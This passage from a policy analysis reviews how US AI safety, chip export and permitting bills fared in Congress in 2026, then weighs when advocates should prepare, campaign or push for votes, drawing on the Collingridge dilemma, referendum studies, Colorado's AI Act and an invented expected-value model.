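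By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had backed a kill switch at an event covered in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Trump had also said he favoured kill switches. Guthrie and Lieu both rejected a slowdown at the event, and Lieu presented his bill as a safety measure that wouldn't stop anyone from developing AI. This may have made the bill easier to support while other politicians were demanding a pause. But Lieu had his text before Sanders announced the superintelligence ban, so the contrast with the ban can't explain why he wrote it.

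### An old bill with new contents, and a new bill with an old demand

In November 2023 the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. It mainly covered AI used in critical infrastructure and in decisions about things like jobs, housing and credit. Companies would largely have certified their own compliance with federal standards.

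In September 2026, Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising the proposal. The new version was about catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. Klobuchar said developers would have to work with government experts to test their models. WLRN cites a Politico report that drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models do.

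Calling this a revival is a bit generous, since the 2023 text seems to have contributed little to the new purpose, but the partnership between its sponsors survived. Thune was the second-ranking Republican in a Senate minority in 2023. By 2026 he was majority leader and largely decided which bills reached the floor, and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. An early bill may be worth supporting because it involves a legislator who will later have power, even if nobody uses its wording again. This bill still didn't get a vote in time, and Thune and Cruz will lose those positions in January.

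The superintelligence ban is nearly the reverse. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but shortly before Coxon's resignation. Although the bill was new, the Future of Life Institute had made similar demands before. In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months, and in 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

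Some Democrats soon built on the ban, but no committee has acted on it. Abdul El-Sayed, now senator-elect for Michigan, proposed also banning AI systems that design more capable ones, and Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems, according to Crowell & Moring. In the first week of December, a new group, Irreplaceable, began a campaign of at least $1 million to halt frontier development, according to AP.

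Some bills do seem to be responses to the surge. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler cited the hack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would ask a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. In October, three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced a bill on AI risk management and security (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Warner had published a broad AI framework in July, so the October bill may draw on earlier work.

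### Chip export controls

Bills to keep advanced AI chips out of China have got much further than the safety bills. Attention to them surged for a different reason, a spy scandal, and they had support from politicians who care more about competition with China than about AI accidents. We therefore can't learn much from them about how Congress treats proposals for safer AI, but they are good evidence of how a sudden event can help a bill that is already written.

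Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Members of both parties then pressed for three bills, all of which they had written earlier:

| Bill | What it would do | Before the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Crack down on smuggling | Introduced in May 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips | Passed a House committee 42 to 2 in January 2026 |
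| MATCH Act | Press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Introduced by spring 2026 |

The sponsors wanted to attach the three chip bills to the annual defence act. The House had passed its version in July by 219 to 206, while the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Accounts of where the chip bills stood in November differ. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that all three were already in the Senate's version. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described a chip export ban as part of a proposed Senate amendment and noted that the House's version had nothing comparable. If the Korea Times is right, the scandal mainly helped the bills survive the final negotiations.

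On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker to approve adding the bills to the annual defence act, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the final negotiations changed the bills very little. Congress had not released the act's final text or voted on it by 5 December. But it has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills have a very good chance of becoming law.

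A similar attempt, the GAIN AI Act, failed a year earlier. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. It had support from both parties, and its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, also backs the OVERWATCH Act. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that negotiators left it out of the 2025 defence act. Nvidia and the White House had lobbied against it.

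This is about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the AI record. In both years the proposal was ready and had sponsors from both parties, who were trying to get it into the same annual bill. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive was in disgrace, Democrats had just won an election and the White House was less hostile. It had added provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres to the OVERWATCH Act, though it had not endorsed the three bills. These changes seem to have mattered more than another year of preparation. The failed attempt may also have helped, because it gave Banks a public record of Nvidia's lobbying, which he used when he questioned Huang.

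The surge also changed what the bills would do. As introduced, the OVERWATCH Act gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. The version lawmakers circulated in November would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, warns against adding the chip bills to the defence act. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the defence act to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for this and now regrets it, because foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Congress did not let the president relax the rule until the defence act signed in January 2013. He thinks the chip bills would similarly push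 customers towards Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026.

The comparison is a useful reminder of how long a mistake made during a scandal can last. It is less persuasive for chips, because China is trying to replace Nvidia whatever Congress does, and Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China. The chip bills are also less rushed than their timing suggests, because they had months of scrutiny before the scandal, including a committee vote.

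### What Congress enacted

The energy bill became law on 3 December. The Senate had passed it 63 to 32 on 19 November and the House had approved it on 1 December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). By then it was the surge's main legislative result for AI, though much of it isn't about AI.

Most of the law speeds up federal approval of large projects, partly by limiting environmental lawsuits. Committee leaders had been negotiating it since early 2025. In response to voters' anger about electricity bills, it also requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources (Neenan 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Administration officials expect the law to lead to more data centres.

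Supporters of faster permitting thus used public concern about AI to advance a proposal they already had, and the result may speed up AI development. People who worry about frontier models helped create some of that concern but gained nothing from it in this case. Advocates who draw attention to AI can't choose which existing proposal benefits.

### Did older proposals do better?

The table shows how far the federal proposals had got by 5 December. A proposal is "older" if legislators had a draft before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July or, for the chip bills, before the Nvidia scandal.

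| Proposal | Older? | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting and data-centre electricity | Partly, with a public text only on 30 September | Enacted |
| Three chip bills | Yes | Approved for the final defence act |
| Eleven bills from the GAAIA draft | Yes | Cleared the House Science Committee in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, by eight days | In committee |
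| Thune–Klobuchar bill | In name | Under revision |
| Ban on superintelligence | No, though the demand was | Introduced |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No | Announced |

No wholly new proposal got past introduction, which is what Friedman would have predicted. But the new proposals had only three months to advance, and the House was away for about half of that time. Having a proposal ready also didn't guarantee that it would pass. In April, Lieu and Obernolte introduced another bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, which packages more than 20 earlier proposals, and Congress has not passed it.

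The proposals that advanced were either part of a larger bill or backed by a president. The EU's rules on general-purpose models were also part of a larger bill. Someone preparing an American safety proposal should therefore probably write a short version that could fit into the defence act. The House's version already includes a small example, a programme to track AI incidents within the Defense Department.

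### What held up the safety bills

The most immediate problem was a lack of time, because the FRONTIER Act arrived in late July and Congress spent most of the autumn campaigning. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package of the GAAIA bills.

Committee jurisdiction made this worse. As a single bill, GAAIA would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. The parts on research and education went to a willing committee and advanced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the safety rules went to two committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science. The Kill Switch Act went to a third, Homeland Security. Splitting the package helped the easier parts advance but left the most contested part on its own. Several senators have proposed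 a special committee to coordinate AI bills, but their proposal has met the same resistance from incoming chairs as the proposed House panel.

The hardest disagreement over content is about pre-emption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports, replacing the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

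The election probably made a quick deal less likely. In September, a Democrat who wanted audits had a reason to accept some pre-emption, because Republicans controlled both chambers. After 3 November, that Democrat could expect better terms by waiting two months. Alarm about AI had made these bills popular, but it had also helped produce the election result, so it may have delayed them in the short run. Lieu still wanted to pass the kill switch before January, perhaps because it was simpler and already had Republican support.

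Trump could also veto whatever passes. He has praised company "self-policing", and he could cite the accord to argue that a law is unnecessary. The accord could equally help the bills' supporters, since he and the largest developers have now endorsed outside audits in writing. A sponsor could present an audit requirement as holding companies to what they signed.

If their bills lapse on 3 January, Trahan and Lieu can reintroduce them in a House that their party controls, with Lieu in its fourth-ranking leadership post.

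## When is it better to wait?

Lori Trahan can probably get better terms for the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, than in December 2026, and she loses little by waiting a few weeks for a vote. But she has a bill to bargain over only because its drafters, and the people whose ideas they borrowed, started much earlier. Advocates usually have better reasons to delay a vote or a public campaign than to delay preparation, and they have less room for any delay when they face a deadline.

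### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it. At that stage, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

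Internet security is an example of a problem that became harder to fix over time. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the internet's designers wrote the early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, lost control of it, and disrupted 5–10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded mainly by prosecuting him. By the time the internet was a commercial network with many owners, the insecure design was very hard to replace.

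Acting early has its own danger because a bad rule can also become hard to change. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

Collingridge thought his dilemma was manageable and favoured rules that can be adapted as evidence arrives. A legislature could first require AI companies to disclose what they know, then use the disclosures to write a stricter law. California's SB 53 could serve as the first of these laws. But the plan succeeds only if legislators can still pass the second law once they have the information.

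### Acting before the industry gets stronger

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who thought that early choices about a technology harden through "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". AI investment is growing very quickly. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest flotation in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A rule that cut the company's revenue would once have hurt a fairly small group of private investors, but it would now hurt anyone who holds the shares, including many voters.

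Tobacco is a discouraging precedent for waiting until the evidence is strong, because by then the industry was able to weaken the response. Researchers had strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but cigarette companies were already rich and well organised. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the companies lobbied for a one-line warning on packets and against stronger ones, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The federal government required the one-line warning from 1966, and weaker federal rules then pre-empted efforts by the states.

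Some AI companies, however, use their power to push for regulation. Eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei called for a federal law with mandatory testing and a regulator able to block dangerous releases. Such a law may be easier for a large company to comply with than for a small one. Still, if the biggest developers continue to ask for regulation, their growing power is a weaker reason to hurry.

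### Waiting for rules that won't date

The best argument for waiting is that early rules can go out of date within months. California, New York and Illinois all apply their frontier laws to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less, including some that advanced the frontier (ITHome, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). California's law had been in force for less than a year, and most new models from one of the leading developers already fell below its threshold.

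The threshold made more sense when legislators first adopted it. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* explains that pre-training, the first stage of training, once used 90–99% of the total computing power, and that more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also get large improvements in other ways, such as training a model on another model's outputs.

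Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. A lower threshold could become outdated by covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Restricting the rule to large developers would exclude some of these models, but legislators would have to guess how many.

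Company scientists haven't agreed on a better measure either. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set their own limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but pointed out that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

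Waiting helps only if legislators would know more afterward. If the best measure for deciding which companies to cover keeps changing, a legislature that waits until 2028 could set a threshold that is out of date by 2029. It might do better to pass the main duties now and let an agency revise the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that governments be able to replace the threshold's measure as well as its number. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix a law whose main duties were a mistake, so the case for waiting is stronger when legislators are unsure what to require than when they are unsure which companies to cover.

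### Do failed policies pass anyway?

Some advocates assume that a good policy will pass eventually, so a successful campaign only brings it forward by a few years. If they are right, losing a vote does limited harm. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested this assumption using more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces his abstract.

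He compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, using votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote probably has about as much underlying support as one that gets 49.5%, so which one passes is nearly random. If the policies that narrowly passed are much more likely to be in force decades later, the result of the vote is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

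A narrow win raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by about 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed in the first few years or decades, but then the number levelled off.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examined 1,640 local referendums on preserving open land and found a similar pattern over a shorter period. In the five years after a close vote, towns that lost passed about 0.28 more referendums than towns that won. Gill and colleagues take their results to mean that nearly half of the losing towns tried again and over a quarter succeeded. On average, the losing towns' funding for land never caught up with that of the winners.

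Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to people losing interest once a vote is over. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds about a policy after it passed. But people have not lost interest in AI. In his data, policies that got more news coverage before the vote were less persistent, so AI laws may be easier to repeal than most, and failed AI bills more likely to come back. His smaller sample from Congress also suggests that failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form, much as SB 53 followed SB 1047.

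Neither study compares campaigns that started early with campaigns that started late, so they don't show when an advocate should begin. They do suggest that losing a winnable vote can seriously set back a campaign, and that a badly written law could last for decades, which is a reason to take more time over the text.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act was an early law that did not last. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Developers of these systems and the businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators passed it in 2024 and tried but failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

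Critics said Colorado's AI law was too broad, would burden local businesses and left them unsure how to comply. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April, a judge granted a request from xAI and Colorado's attorney general for the state to hold off enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

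Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so Colorado's original AI law never took effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The new law is due to start in January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Instead, businesses must tell people when they use automated tools in these decisions, and explain more to anyone who gets a bad result.

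Someone who favours waiting could say that Colorado spent two years arriving at a law it might have passed in 2026 without the fight. In the meantime, the White House used the original act as its main example of a harmful state law. This criticism is fair, but the 2024 act may have made the replacement possible. Once it passed, strict rules would eventually take effect unless legislators changed it, so businesses had a reason to accept a milder law. Without the act, businesses would have faced no rules if legislators did nothing.

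Colorado may not be an exception to Freitas-Groff's findings, because he counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was still in force, and the 2026 law might qualify. But workers who wanted employers to test their software for discrimination have lost most of what the 2024 act promised. Advocates who care about a specific duty should therefore expect it to survive less often than his figures suggest.

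### An invented example: start now or in two years?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when delay matters. Suppose that policy windows open at random, once every two years on average, and that an advocacy group needs two years to prepare a proposal. When a window opens, the chance of a law is 30% if the proposal is ready and 5% if it isn't.

To find the expected number of successes, multiply the years by the rate of windows and by the chance of success in each window. Over four years, the sums are:

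| | Start now | Start in two years |
|---|---|---|
| While unprepared | 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10 |
| While ready | 2 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Expected successes | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Chance of at least one law | 30% | 10% |

The last row uses this formula:

chance of at least one law = 1 − exp(−expected successes)

If successes happen at random and independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−expected successes), where exp(−expected successes) is the chance of none. The expected number can't itself be used as the probability because it can be greater than 1, as it is for a group that starts now and keeps going for ten years.

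Over ten years, starting now gives 1.25 expected successes and a 71% chance of at least one law, compared with 1.00 and 63% for starting in two years. The early start adds 0.25 expected successes over either four or ten years, but this more than triples the four-year total and raises the ten-year total by only a quarter. This is because the late starter is ready for six years of the longer period and none of the shorter one.

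Now suppose that starting early provokes organised opposition or loses the group credibility, as critics of early advocacy describe. This backlash lowers the 0.30 chance for the group that starts now but not for the group that waits. Over ten years, the early starter's expected successes are 0.05 plus 4 times the reduced chance, which exceeds 1.00 only if the reduced chance stays above about 0.24.

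| Horizon | Start now, no backlash | Start in two years | Starting now is better if its chance per window stays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 30% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 6 years | 48% | 33% | 0.18 |
| 10 years | 71% | 63% | 0.24 |
| 20 years | 94% | 92% | 0.27 |

Waiting is better over a four-year horizon only if a backlash would cancel the whole benefit of being prepared, but over a twenty-year horizon it is better even if a backlash would only cut the chance of passing from 0.30 to 0.26. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable soon can therefore tolerate far more backlash than someone planning for decades.

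The result also depends on whether waiting avoids the backlash, which is much of what Green-Lowe and Leicht disagree about. If Green-Lowe is right that a bill draws opposition whenever it is introduced, the backlash lowers the late starter's chance as much as the early starter's. Starting now is then better over any of these horizons, as long as being prepared helps at all.

Starting early doesn't help, however, when the horizon is very short. Over two years, both groups are unprepared the whole time, and each has about a 5% chance. On Green-Lowe's timeline, a federal law would take about 20 months after passing to bind companies. If the rules must be in force within four years, that leaves about 28 months to pass the law, and the early starter's chance drops from 30% to about 10%. This is a good reason to begin with an existing draft, such as the FRONTIER Act or the Illinois law. A group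 with a finished proposal and two years to use it would have a 26% chance.

The model leaves out the possibility that windows will become more common as AI improves, or that a group that prepares early will run out of money before one opens, as CAIP did. It also treats every law as equally good. If two more years of work would produce a much better law, waiting could be worthwhile even though it lowers the chance of passing one.

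### Delaying preparation, a campaign or a vote

"Start now" could mean drafting a bill, campaigning for it in public or asking legislators to vote on it. Advocates can delay any one of these without delaying the others.

**Preparation** is usually the worst thing to delay. Drafting a bill and discussing it with congressional staff attracts little opposition, so a group that prepares quietly can expect to keep most of the 0.30. Parts of the draft will become outdated, but updating a computing threshold takes much less time than writing a new bill. A group might still reasonably wait if it has only enough money for a year or two and expects no opportunity to pass the bill in that time.

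The case for waiting is stronger for **a public campaign**, because this is the part most likely to provoke a backlash. A group with a finished draft could wait until an incident makes people receptive. But a campaign may also help windows open. In the invented example, suppose that campaigning raises the rate of windows from 0.5 to 0.6 a year and lowers the chance of success in each from 0.30 to 0.25. The two effects cancel, leaving 0.15 expected successes a year once the group is ready, with or without the campaign. Waiting is better if the campaign would do more to alert opponents than to get the subject onto the agenda. However, a movement that takes years to build has to start before the incident.

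Delaying a vote makes sense when supporters have a specific reason to expect more votes or a better text soon, as Trahan does. The tobacco case shows the danger of accepting a weak federal rule that pre-empts stronger state ones. If neither more votes nor a better text is coming, delay mainly lets public attention fade. Supporters who postponed a vote in 2026 knew when the new Congress would arrive, but someone waiting for the next AI incident doesn't know when it will happen or how much damage it will do.
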